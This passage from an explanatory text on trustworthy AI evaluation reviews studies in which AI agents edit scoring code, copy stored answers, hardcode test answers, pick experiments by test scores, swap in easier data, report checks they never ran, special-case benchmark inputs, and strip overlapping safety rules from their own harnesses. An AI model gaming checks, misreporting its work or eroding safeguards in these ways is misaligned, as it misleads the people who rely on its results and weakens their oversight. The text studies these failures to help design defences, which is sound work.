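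Judges from different companies may share many errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which models trained on grade-school mathematics raised their judge's pass rate without becoming more accurate, and the judge's errors carried over to judges from other model families. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion.

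Two judges can also make the same mistake because they follow the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when given the list of criteria, but preferred the answers from before training when not given the list. Training had made the answers more complete, which many criteria rewarded, but less factually correct and less concise. This happened even when training used the stronger judge. A second evaluation should therefore also ask for an overall opinion without the original criteria.

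Two judges may disagree simply because one is stricter, so disagreement alone isn't evidence of gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore looks at whether the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge grows during training. A constant difference in strictness can't make the gap grow. It also doesn't affect how versions rank, but it can affect which ones pass a fixed bar. For example, a judge that is always two points too generous will pass some filters that should fail.

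### Changing the scoring code

When an AI agent develops a model, the scoring code and test data may sit in the same workspace as the training code. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is a benchmark that measures what agents do with that access. Its three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying CIFAR-10 images, and classifying sentences as positive or negative. In each run, an agent could edit the code to improve the model's score. The benchmark logged the agent's edits and the files the training code opened. Where the agent could change the scoring code, the benchmark also compared the reported score with a separate reference score.

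The researchers tested two defences. One calculates the official score with a clean copy of the scoring code outside the workspace, and the other blocks access to the test data during training. They first ran 120 scripted attacks per arrangement on each of two language models. They then ran two types of agent that were told to improve the score but were not told to cheat, with 240 runs in total per arrangement and model. The rates were the same for both language models.

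| Defence | Scripted tampering with the score succeeded | Scripted access to test data succeeded | Unscripted runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No test data in training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped one attack and had no effect on the other. The unscripted agents tried to change the scoring code in half the runs, but the logs contained no attempt to use test data during training. A clean copy of the scoring code was therefore enough to defend against these agents. This defence increased the typical running time by about 25% to 31%, mostly because the agents triggered more evaluations.

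The 50% rate combines two types of agent, so it may not describe either. The benchmark also counts any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, which could include harmless edits, although reported scores did tend to exceed the reference scores where agents could edit the script. The logs can miss files opened through a separate program, so agents may have accessed the data even though the logs show no access. The benchmark's false-positive rate of zero comes from runs in which the agent made no edits, which is an easy test for a detector that looks for edits.

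Both language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, were small and open, so the rates may not carry over to stronger agents. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave programming tasks to stronger, commercial coding agents and saw explicit gaming by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An AI judge was very good at spotting the clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little.

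Reading the answers can inflate a score far more than ordinary selection does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that agents found stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers, getting a perfect score on 47 contract-analysis cases. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1%. The researchers noticed the copying because one reference answer was a mistake that no honest analysis would have produced. Blocking access to files doesn't help if an agent has memorized the answers from its training data.

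### Looking for bugs only when the score disappoints

Scoring code also contains ordinary mistakes, and people are more likely to look for them after a bad result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes two bugs that pushed scores in opposite directions. In the first, an optimiser was rewriting the instructions for a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and it replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the scoring code silently entered a 3 for every rating. Human ratings were often close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the broken instructions as the best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

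In the other case, a revised prompt produced correct answers in a new format, which crashed the scoring code. Either the run halted, or the new prompt scored 0% and the run immediately returned to the old one, so the failure could not be mistaken for progress.

Simmons and colleagues note that people tend to settle ambiguous choices in their own favour. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" using cutoffs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is clearly wrong, so researchers can justify whichever one helps their result.

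The bias remains even if every correction is right. Suppose the filter's 880 successes include 20 that the judge should have failed, and its 120 failures include 20 that the judge should have passed. The mistakes cancel out, so 88% is the correct score. The team, disappointed, reviews all 120 failures and corrects the 20 mistakes. The score rises to 90%, exactly the pass bar, but it is now two points too high because the 20 mistakes among the successes remain uncorrected.

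Reviewing 120 successes as well would hardly help. Only one success in 44 is a mistake, compared with one failure in six, so the team would find about 3 of the 20 mistaken successes, and the score would be 89.7%. To keep the score unbiased, the team has to review the same proportion of successes as of failures, which here means all 880 successes.

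## What happens when AI agents run the development loop?

AI agents can run hundreds of trials without supervision, and they can use anything they have access to in order to raise the score. They seem to overfit little when they see only scores from a large validation set, but they often use the answers if they can access them.

### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a short program that hands the development loop to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code. A person writes the instructions and fixes the scoring code. The agent may edit one file, which contains the code for building and training a small language model. It then repeats four steps:

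1. Change the training code.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Measure how well the model predicts text in a validation set.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise undo it.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that an AI agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

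The test on a larger model gives some protection against luck, because chance variation in the small model's scores is unlikely to carry over. But the 20 changes were tested together, so some of them may do nothing. Even if none of the 700 changes had made any difference and scores had varied only by chance, about six runs would have beaten the best score up to that point. Two changes that had seemed to help in one of Karpathy's sessions, one of them just a new random seed, didn't help in another.

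### Cheap trials and a search over code

According to Kahn, some critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of automated tuning methods that large laboratories have used for years. Karpathy replied that a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful than those methods. Such a model can also make the score misleading in new ways.

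The most obvious change is that agents can try many more versions. With 5,000 validation cases, the union bound gives a margin of error of 3.2 points at 95% confidence for 700 versions fixed in advance. Suppose instead that an agent learns only whether each version has beaten the best so far, and that 20 of the 700 do. The margin grows to about 10 points because those 20 improvements could have occurred at more than 10³⁸ different combinations of steps. Bertran and colleagues kept the margin to 4.7 points by capping submissions and improvements in advance. Two days of unsupervised work by an agent would remove most of the protection this provides.

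Agents also search over code. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, points out that researchers usually search a menu of options fixed in advance, whereas an agent can write any program that turns the inputs into predictions. The worst outcome with a menu is a setting that suits the validation data by luck, but an agent's program could include a list of the correct answers.

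An agent has to find the answers before it can write a list of them. A coding agent can usually open any file in its workspace, so it may come across labels, error messages, logs of earlier runs or another agent's solution. A person could also copy a thousand answers from these, but an agent can do it in seconds.

### Hardcoded answers in a recitation checker

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, saw this happen on a real product, an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The software receives an error-prone transcript of a recording. It has to identify the verses, assign each word to its verse and reject recordings that aren't recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates on these three tasks, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.

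The researchers gave the same instructions and an almost empty file to two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent had three separate runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. This first study had no holdout, so the agents improved their programs on the same 258 recordings used for the final score. After every failure, the scoring code printed the correct verses.

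| Agent | Final error score | Experiments per run | Verse numbers written into the final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.062–0.088 | 12–13 | 0, 0 and 0 |
| Codex | 0.005–0.010 | 16–30 | 39, 19 and 41 |

All six runs arrived at the same basic method, which matches short word sequences to find the chapter and then aligns the transcript with its text. After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead. It gained the rest of its lead by adding special cases for the remaining failures. One program had an entry that linked a single garbled transcript to its verse. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the official answers, which scored 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels.

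The count in the last column includes every six-digit verse number in the code, so a few may have had a legitimate use. The instructions did not rule out special cases. Claude Code stopped when its progress stalled and described the remaining failures as unwinnable.

Askarbekuly and colleagues warn that this may not be a lasting difference between the two products, because they ran each agent only three times on one task. Gabor and colleagues saw explicit gaming by both agents on programming problems.

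### The same task with a holdout

For a second study, the researchers changed four things:

- They set aside 107 of the 258 recordings as a holdout, and scored each final program on it themselves.
- The failure reports no longer showed the correct verses.
- They told both agents about the holdout and said that memorised answers wouldn't help on it.
- Every run started in a fresh folder with no trace of other runs.

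None of the new programs contained hardcoded verse numbers. The table shows the error scores.

| Run | Recordings used in the search | Holdout, without the rejection task | Holdout, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.088 | 0.588 |
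| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex's core method transferred best to new recordings, with an average error of 0.085 on the first two tasks, against 0.121 for Claude Code. After the first study, the researchers had expected Codex's programs to do poorly on new recordings. The programs tested this time were new, so the result doesn't show that the hardcoded ones from the first study would have worked on new recordings.

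The researchers had also predicted that Codex would have a larger gap between its search and holdout scores. It did, by 0.231 to 0.052, but one recording caused nearly all of the difference. The holdout had only two recordings that weren't recitation, and the second Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. Without the rejection task, Codex's average gap falls to 0.065, while the other stays at 0.052.

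Of the three Codex runs, the second stopped after eight experiments with a search error of 0.045. The other two ran 20 and 22 experiments and reached 0.008, but did about as well as the second on the holdout. The extra optimisation therefore cut the search error more than fivefold with almost no improvement on new recordings, though it did no harm either. Fregonara and colleagues found the same pattern when they tuned models on test data.

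Because all four changes came at once, the study can't show which of them stopped the hardcoding. In its conclusion, the paper credits one paragraph that told the agents about the holdout, but in its analysis it says that only an experiment varying that paragraph alone could settle the question.

The best Codex program has replaced the app's hand-built software. The new program's error on the holdout was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old software. That gap overstates the improvement, partly because the old software accepted one of the two recordings that weren't recitation. Without the rejection task, its error is 0.26. The researchers also acknowledge that they picked the winning program by its holdout score, so its 0.079 is probably slightly too low.

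### Leaks between runs

The researchers used fresh folders because of problems during the second study. One Codex run shared a version-control database with the other runs, and used it to read the first study's logs and a solution that Claude Code was still working on. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory, but the notes had no effect because the researchers never reused a folder. The researchers discarded and restarted the contaminated runs.

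Leaks like these weaken repeated runs as evidence. If three runs reach the same solution independently, the method is probably robust, but if the second and third copied the first, their agreement is not evidence of robustness. An agent can also spoil a holdout by saving what it learned from a final test in a memory note. The next search then starts with information about the test results, even if its workspace contains no test data.

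### Test files within reach

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) deliberately left held-out test files in a folder that agents could open, but told the agents not to use them to develop their methods. The researchers ran six combinations of language model and agent software on 50 research tasks, ten of which came from MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions.

An AI auditor then searched the records of all 300 runs for 14 kinds of violation. Two of them concern gaming:

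- *Test-case exploitation* means letting test data shape the method, for example by training on it, tuning on it or repeatedly adapting to test results.
- *Evaluator gaming* means raising the score by exploiting how a fixed evaluator calculates it, without improving what it is supposed to measure.

The auditor found at least one of the two in 88% of the MLE-Bench runs. The definition covers copying answers, but also scoring several versions on the test data and keeping the best, which many human developers do, so 88% isn't the share of agents that copied answers. The environment was also designed to make misuse easy to observe, so the rate doesn't estimate how often agents would find test data in a well-protected one.

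The rate was 48.3% across MLE-Bench and a second set of ten tasks, which asked for mathematical constructions such as dense packings of circles. Each set had 60 runs, so the rate on the mathematical tasks must have been about 8%. Those tasks have no hidden labels to find, and the evaluator checks each construction directly. The two sets differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the opportunity to game the evaluation matters a great deal.

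The auditor is fairly reliable. On 60 other runs that experts had annotated, 87% of its findings matched a violation the experts had marked, and it found 83% of the experts' violations. It was less accurate about which kind of violation had occurred, so the 88% has some error in both directions.

Misleading reports were more common than gaming and accounted for more than half of all findings. In one run, an agent combined several image classifiers and reran its selection procedure on 40 resamples of the data to see how often it would pick each one. It then added a different classifier. It reported that the chosen core had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, but only one classifier had. Two others had appeared in 62.5% and 55%, and the agent had never run the check on the new one.

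### Choosing experiments by their test scores

An agent can misuse test data without opening the files if it sees test scores when choosing which experiment to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. Each system runs many experiments and uses a built-in reward function to pick the most promising.

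The researchers invented a task that the language models couldn't have seen in training, which was to work out a hidden rule for classifying sequences of coloured shapes. They then tested each reward function as follows:

1. Let the system complete 20 projects, and keep a log of every experiment.
2. From each project, take five experiments that rank in the same order on training, validation and test data.
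3. Ask the reward function to choose the best of the five, ten times per project.
4. Reverse the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score now has the worst test score. Leave the other scores unchanged and ask again.

A reward function that ignored test scores would choose in the same way both times.

| System | Chose the best by validation score: original, then reversed | Chose the worst by validation score: original, then reversed |
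|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, then 43.5% | 1%, then 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82%, then 31.5% | 0%, then 49% |

Test scores influenced the choice in both systems. In about half the trials with reversed scores, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best test score even though it was the worst on everything else.

The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates published results. Validation and test scores rarely disagree so completely, and when they agree, adding test scores doesn't change the reward function's choice. The inflation would be largest when a system has many experiments of nearly equal quality.

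In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect method would score only 80% or 70% on average. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They found no sign that either system had trained on test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. It reported 100% accuracy in three of those runs. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the substitution.

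The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy benchmarks more often when it had access to the best previous scores on them. It picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time with those scores, and 18% without them.

These problems are hard to see in a finished paper. An AI auditor that read only the paper was right about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old, so newer systems may behave differently.

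### When agents see only scores

Bertran and colleagues found little sign of overfitting in agents that saw only scores, which need not contradict these findings. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave the agents the labels and pushed them to maximise the score. The AIRA2 agents also did better when a separate program held the labels.

Neither study varied only access. The clearest evidence that access matters comes from *RewardHackingAgents*, in which a clean copy of the scoring code was enough to prevent compromised scores, but the agents ran on small models.

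Hiding the labels also helps little when the validation set has very few cases, as with the six models in *cua-speedrun*. The amount of overfitting therefore depends on the size of the validation set as well as on what the agent can read.

### Three searches tested on later data

Shin ran the loop on a small set of economic data and then tested the results on later years. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat. An earlier study had proposed a method that drops some forecasters and moves the weights of the rest closer to equal, but it gave no rule for choosing the method's two settings in real time, so Shin asked Claude Code to find one.

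The agent could edit one script, and a fixed program scored each version by its typical forecast error on 65 quarters up to the end of 2016. A log recorded every attempt. Shin ran three separate searches with 661 trials in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, then scored each final method on it once. The table gives each method's error divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

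| Search | Trials | Search data | Later data | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

The first two searches kept about 39% of their improvement on the later data. The third had a better search score than the first but did worse on that data than the simple average. Someone who had run only the third search, without a holdout, would have reported a 19% improvement for a method that then made forecasts 9% worse.

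Overfitting probably explains part of this decline, but the later years were also different. The simple average's error roughly doubled, mainly because of the pandemic. Without 2020, the first method kept nearly all of its improvement. The best method from the original study, which no agent had worked on, also got worse, going from 0.916 to 0.974.

The later data cover only 36 quarters, and neither of the two improvements is statistically significant (P = 0.18 and 0.13). Shin also warns that the language model may have learned about those years in training, even though the data weren't in its workspace. The holdout makes the second method more believable, but it doesn't prove that the method will keep beating the average.

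The log also shows that the agent drifted from its instructions. It was told "Do not try to combine with other methods", but also encouraged to try more radical approaches if progress stalled. In the second search, it largely abandoned the original method and built a new one that ranks the forecasters and corrects their biases. The third search stayed closest to the assignment and was the one that failed on later data.

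When an agent runs the loop, a rule stated only in its instructions is weaker than one enforced by code. A simple check can detect an edit to the scoring program and reject the trial, but no such check can determine whether a script still counts as the original method, and the agent can score higher by abandoning that method.

### Speed gains that don't carry over

Large validation sets and hidden answers protect a score against luck and copying, but they don't help if the model will face cases that differ from the ones in the evaluation. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied this problem by having three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) try to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. The loop measured each version on a few configurations, such as particular grid sizes, and kept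 those that produced correct results and ran faster overall. Gallego then ran the final kernel once on a configuration that the loop had never measured.

On the measured configurations, 53 final kernels were at least 5% faster than the original. On the new configuration, 37 of these still were and 16 were not. Gallego looked for the cause of each failure:

- Nine kernels had received their tuning only for the measured configurations.
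- Three used a general strategy that suited the measured data but not the new data.
- Two gave wrong results on the new configuration.
- Two failed for a harmless reason, because the hardware was already running at its limit and left no room for improvement.

In one task, every measured configuration had a parameter d equal to 2. Claude Opus wrote a special path for that value and called it "the benchmark case", though nobody had told the models to game the benchmark. The kernel became 8.14 times as fast with d = 2 but slightly slower than the original with d = 3.

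Anyone who repeats the measurement with d = 2 will find the same speed-up, so luck doesn't explain the result. But it would be a mistake to describe the kernel as eight times faster in general.

Tuning to known cases can also be legitimate. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that kernels get their speed from knowing the size of their inputs, and that a test with different sizes would measure robustness instead of optimisation. The paper objects only to shortcuts that give wrong answers, such as returning the input unchanged because every test value is positive. For a user who always has d = 2, an eightfold gain is worth a small loss elsewhere. But the instructions in Gallego's tasks asked for code that would work with any configuration, so the narrow tuning counts as a failure.

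The 30% failure rate probably understates how often the kernels relied on recognising the test. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four kernels contained a special path for it. Those four kernels passed the final test and are counted among the 37 successes. Gallego then repeated the searches with and without that hint. All four special paths disappeared when the hint was removed. On the held-out configuration, one model's final kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the hint and 0.68 times without it.

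### Losing safeguards one edit at a time

Some agents use the loop to improve themselves. They edit their own harness, which includes the prompts and rules around the model, and an acceptance test keeps an edit if the agent then completes more tasks. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows how this process can remove safeguards even when every accepted edit looks harmless.

One of their agents handles accounts for several people and has four overlapping rules against using someone else's password. Two of the rules are each enough to prevent this on their own. If an edit deletes one of them, the other still works, so the acceptance test result doesn't change. The second rule may also be deleted a few edits later.

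The researchers ran 411 improvement loops. In 393 of them, they forced the agent to propose deleting one safeguard at each step, so those loops measure which deletions an acceptance test accepts, not how often agents try to delete safeguards. Five of six password loops ended without adequate protection when the test accepted any higher score, compared with none of six when it required a statistically significant improvement. Deleting a rule hardly affected task success in these loops, so most of the acceptances were due to chance.

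A significance test gives much less protection when a safeguard makes the agent less successful at its tasks. Deleting the safeguard then brings a real improvement, and the test accepts it with a probability of about

Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645),

where g is the average gain in task success, n is the number of tasks in the batch, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single task. Suppose that deleting a rule raises task success by 10 percentage points and σ is 0.4. The test accepts the deletion about 30% of the time with 20 tasks, and 86% of the time with 120.

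A larger batch makes the deletion more likely here, even though it is the usual remedy for noise. The effect also appeared in a simulated operations service, where a rule that required the agent to ask permission lowered its task success by about 15 points. All six loops kept adequate protection with 20 tasks per batch, but all six lost it with 40.

Checking each new version for harm doesn't fully solve the problem, because a version with one working safeguard can look as safe as a version with three. In one loop, the acceptance test included a check for new harm, but three deletions passed without the check detecting any. The final harness misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the model used in the loop, but in 57.5% with a weaker model.

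In the other 18 loops, the agent could rewrite its harness freely and was told to make it cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a whole rule but often weakened the checks inside one. Two measures preserved the overlapping protection, So and colleagues found. One was to make the safety rules uneditable. The other was to switch off each remaining safeguard in turn and accept an edit only if the others still prevented the harm.

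## What must be fixed in advance, and what can be done after a breach?

A team can try anything during development, but it must fix its plan for the final test before it sees a test result. Otherwise it can later decide any open question in its own favour without noticing. A result that follows the plan is *confirmatory*, while any other result is *exploratory* and needs a fresh test.

### A freeze for the harmful-request filter

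For the filter, a complete freeze would fit on a page or two, plus the data and code.

| What the team fixes | What it writes down |
|---|---|
| Items and their assignment | All 10,000 prompts with their labels, and the set that each belongs to. Rewordings of one request go into the same set. |
| Evaluator version | The scoring code, and the exact version and settings of the judge model |
| Judge instructions | The full text, and what happens if the judge refuses or gives an unreadable verdict |
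| Cut-off rule | Use the cut-off that gets the most validation prompts right |
| Pass bar | At least 900 of the 1,000 test prompts right |
| Search budget | At most 20 versions on the validation set, and one on the test set |
| Selection and stopping | Highest validation score wins. If the test run crashes, rerun the same version. |
| Exclusions | Remove no test prompts. Count unreadable outputs as errors. |
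| Analysis | Accuracy with a 95% interval, and a comparison with the current filter on the same prompts |

The cut-off entry is a rule because the team can't know the best number until it has built the filter. A rule can also determine the split. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) assigned each test question to a set by a hash, a number computed from the question's identity. Adding or removing a question doesn't move the others, so nobody has a reason to reshuffle.

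Vaccaro's registration template for experiments with AI agents adds some details that teams easily forget. Researchers record the date they used a commercial model, because the provider may change the model's behaviour without changing its name. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. If they expect to adjust the design, they write down in advance the conditions for doing so. The filter team could write that it will switch to a named second judge if the first disagrees with people on more than 5 of 100 validation answers.

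### What registration, hashes and custody prove

A team can *register* its freeze by depositing the frozen plan with a public registry, which dates it. The date shows that the plan existed by then, but the team may already have run the test. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to declare that they haven't started collecting data, but a dishonest team can sign that declaration falsely. The date also doesn't show how many other plans the team registered.

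*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to rule out a secret first run in studies that use language models as research tools. Researchers finish their procedure on current models, list the future models that would qualify, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first of these to be released. The median wait in the paper's study was about ten days. The protection is partial, because on four of the six models released after registration, at least one manipulated set-up still worked. Someone could privately register many set-ups and publish only the one that survived, so Thomas, Gligorić and Shah also favour a public registry of all such plans.

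A *file hash* is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. With SHA-256, changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint. The team can publish the hash of its test set without revealing the prompts, and later show that it used the same file. If the secret is short, like a random seed, the team adds a long random string, called a salt, to it before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every likely seed until one matched.

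A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since an outsider received the original hash, but not that the file was right. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied how well language models find faults in other models' work. In one experiment, the auditing model read the wrong program in 384 readings. The automated checks passed because they tested only whether every condition used the same code, and all of them used the same wrong program.

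With *separate custody*, someone outside the development team holds the test data and runs the test. This keeps the answers from the developers, but every score they receive still gives them outcome access, so methods such as Thresholdout and the Ladder restrict the feedback.

Readers also need to know who else has the data. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the statements and solutions except for a holdout of 50. If those 50 are a random sample, an outsider could check whether OpenAI's models do better on the other 250. But near a score of 50%, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of almost 8 points, so the outsider could detect only a large advantage.

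### The locks in SlowLab

Ding and Feng (2026) used most of these tools in one study, *SlowLab*. They had AI agents run a simulated greenhouse for a year on each of 48 test sites and then recommend one set of growing conditions. A private evaluator scored the recommendation by its profit in weather that the agent hadn't seen. Their main aim was to compare three cheap language models with a conventional optimiser.

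Before the run, Ding and Feng locked the code, prompts, settings and model identities. The program would start only if the hashes of all 167 locked files matched. They published salted hashes of the seeds that generated the test sites, and they locked the analysis code while the agents were still working, before any score existed.

They left the registration documents out of the lock. They uploaded those documents before the run but recorded their hashes only afterwards, so a reader has to trust the upload history for the hypotheses and planned tests.

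The locks also kept a bug in place. The optimiser and a forecasting tool received the greenhouse settings in a different order from the one used in their training, and the earlier checks missed this because they tested only another path through the code. Ding and Feng found the error partway through the study and corrected it under a new lock. They chose the optimiser's search radius again by the same rule, reran all 192 of its campaigns with the same sites and seeds, and reran 26 language-model campaigns from the point where the bug first affected them. They then repeated the locked analysis and published both sets of results. The table shows how far each model fell short of the optimiser, in euros per square metre.

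| Model | Original shortfall | Corrected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.09 (P < 0.001) | 5.60 (P < 0.001) |
| GLM | 1.43 (P = 0.29) | 3.99 (P < 0.001) |
| MiMo | 2.05 (P = 0.044) | 4.71 (P < 0.001) |

The correction made the main finding much stronger, so publishing only the new numbers would have looked suspicious. The correction also weakened another result. MiMo's improvement over its own first recommendation was significant in the original analysis (P = 0.031) but not in the corrected one (P = 0.064).

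### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A freeze can make a score trustworthy without showing how the agent achieved it. An agent might run 87 experiments and report an excellent program that it could have written without any of them. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, designed the Discovery Certification Protocol to test for this. The researchers register the task, model, budget, baseline, selection rule and analysis before the agent starts. The agent's final result then has to pass two gates, with an optional third:

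1. On sealed test data, the result beats the baseline by a margin set in advance, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.
2. Fresh copies of the agent try to match the score by any valid method. They get the original starting information and any web pages the first agent read, but none of its experimental results. A single success refutes the claim.
3. Pairs of fresh agents continue from the same point, one with real measurements and the other with uninformative replies. The real measurements have to help by a set amount.

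If all n attempts at the second gate fail, the chance that another attempt would succeed is at most

1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance of error. With 96 failures and α = 0.01, the limit is 4.7%. The gate can still miss rare successes. If fresh agents match the score 1% of the time, all 96 attempts will fail in 38% of audits.

Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on several tasks. In a packing problem, a fresh agent beat the original score, which refuted the claim. On two real data sets, all 96 attempts failed by a wide margin. This was to be expected because the scored result was a table of 16 values, and the fresh agents had to guess eight of them, which the first agent had measured. The results on both data sets were inconclusive at the third gate.

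A formal certificate requires an independent authority to approve the plan, hold the sealed test and countersign the outcome. Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves and issued no certificates.

### When a frozen plan may change

Some changes are legitimate even after the team has seen results. Labels can be wrong, scoring code can have bugs, and a benchmark can become so easy that every model scores near 100%. The danger is that teams make such changes when they help and overlook them when they don't. The following procedure makes that harder:

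1. Write an amendment that gives the reason, the date and every result already known.
2. Have people who can't see which model would gain decide on the change. For labels, they review the prompts without the models' answers, and check successes as thoroughly as failures.
3. Give the changed test a new version number and keep the old version.
4. Rescore every model on the new version, including the baselines.
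5. Report the old and new results together.

Fixing code that failed to carry out a frozen rule is easier to justify than changing the rule. Ning and colleagues did both. In one audit, their checking program wrongly marked two runs as incomplete. Correcting the program changed the third gate's verdict from inconclusive to a pass and left every other audit's verdict unchanged. They report this pass as an ordinary result. In another audit, a fresh agent created an extra file in a protected folder, which made the audit incomplete under the frozen rules. They relaxed the rule after seeing the second gate's scores, and the audit then passed. They call that pass exploratory and list the original verdict beside it.

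If every filter gets at least 995 of the 1,000 prompts right, the test is saturated, and the company should write a harder set for future versions. It can run the current filter on the new set too, but it shouldn't use the new set to overturn a pass that a filter earned under the old rules unless it applies the same standard to every filter in use.

Sometimes a criterion fixed in advance gives a result that the researcher doesn't trust. Eftekharizadeh tested whether language models' explanations of their answers draw on what actually caused those answers. One model met the criterion on one measure, but the interventions being compared differed in size, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass along with the alternative explanations and did not change the criterion.

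### An amendment after three of five runs

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could choose a research question and carry out the study to a finished paper. After a successful pilot, Fujimura froze the system, registered five more runs and promised to report them all. When three had finished, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as the first of the five and cancel the last registered run.

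The pilot had used the same instructions, models and settings, so it was a reasonable example of what the system could do. But Fujimura already knew that it had succeeded, while the cancelled run might have failed. Fujimura reports the change as a deviation, so a reader who objects can leave out the pilot. Leaving it out weakens the result only a little. Five successes in five runs rule out a completion rate below 55% with 95% confidence, and four in four rule out a rate below 47%.

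One of these runs shows why somebody has to compare the final report with the plan. The agent had written a rule for when it could claim an effect, but didn't apply it in the abstract of its first draft. Its planned control tests with scrambled data had produced changes as large as those from the real data. An AI reviewer with access to the records noticed, and the final paper says the effect was not established.

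### Numbered amendments in an audit study

Dong's study has many more amendments, each numbered and with a record of what Dong knew at the time. Several repaired the test materials. In one pilot, the auditor kept flagging reports that were supposed to be free of faults. The auditor was right, because no file in the package performed the calculation that the report described. Dong added the missing script, discarded the pilot readings and started again.

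The record also includes failures to follow the procedure. Dong committed one amendment together with the rebuilt items it governed, and another after two pilot readings it covered. Dong lists both as errata. More seriously, Dong registered one analysis a day after its result existed, in a document that claimed that registration came first. Dong withdrew the document and now describes the analysis as unregistered. Readers can therefore discount that analysis without rejecting the rest, which they couldn't do if Dong had only described the whole study as preregistered.

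### FrontierMath's second version

Public benchmarks need the same treatment, on a larger scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It thought most of the flags were valid, but promised new scores only after people had checked them. It released the second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 in the benchmark. The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports that, of 350 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 removed.

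*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, by backlist, reports that scores rose after the corrections while rankings stayed broadly similar. A rise is to be expected, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the reference answer is wrong. The similar rankings suggest that the errors had affected most models about equally.

Epoch AI kept the old version online, clearly labeled, and began by rescoring only a selection of notable models. As a result, a model with only an old score can't be compared directly with one that has only a new score.

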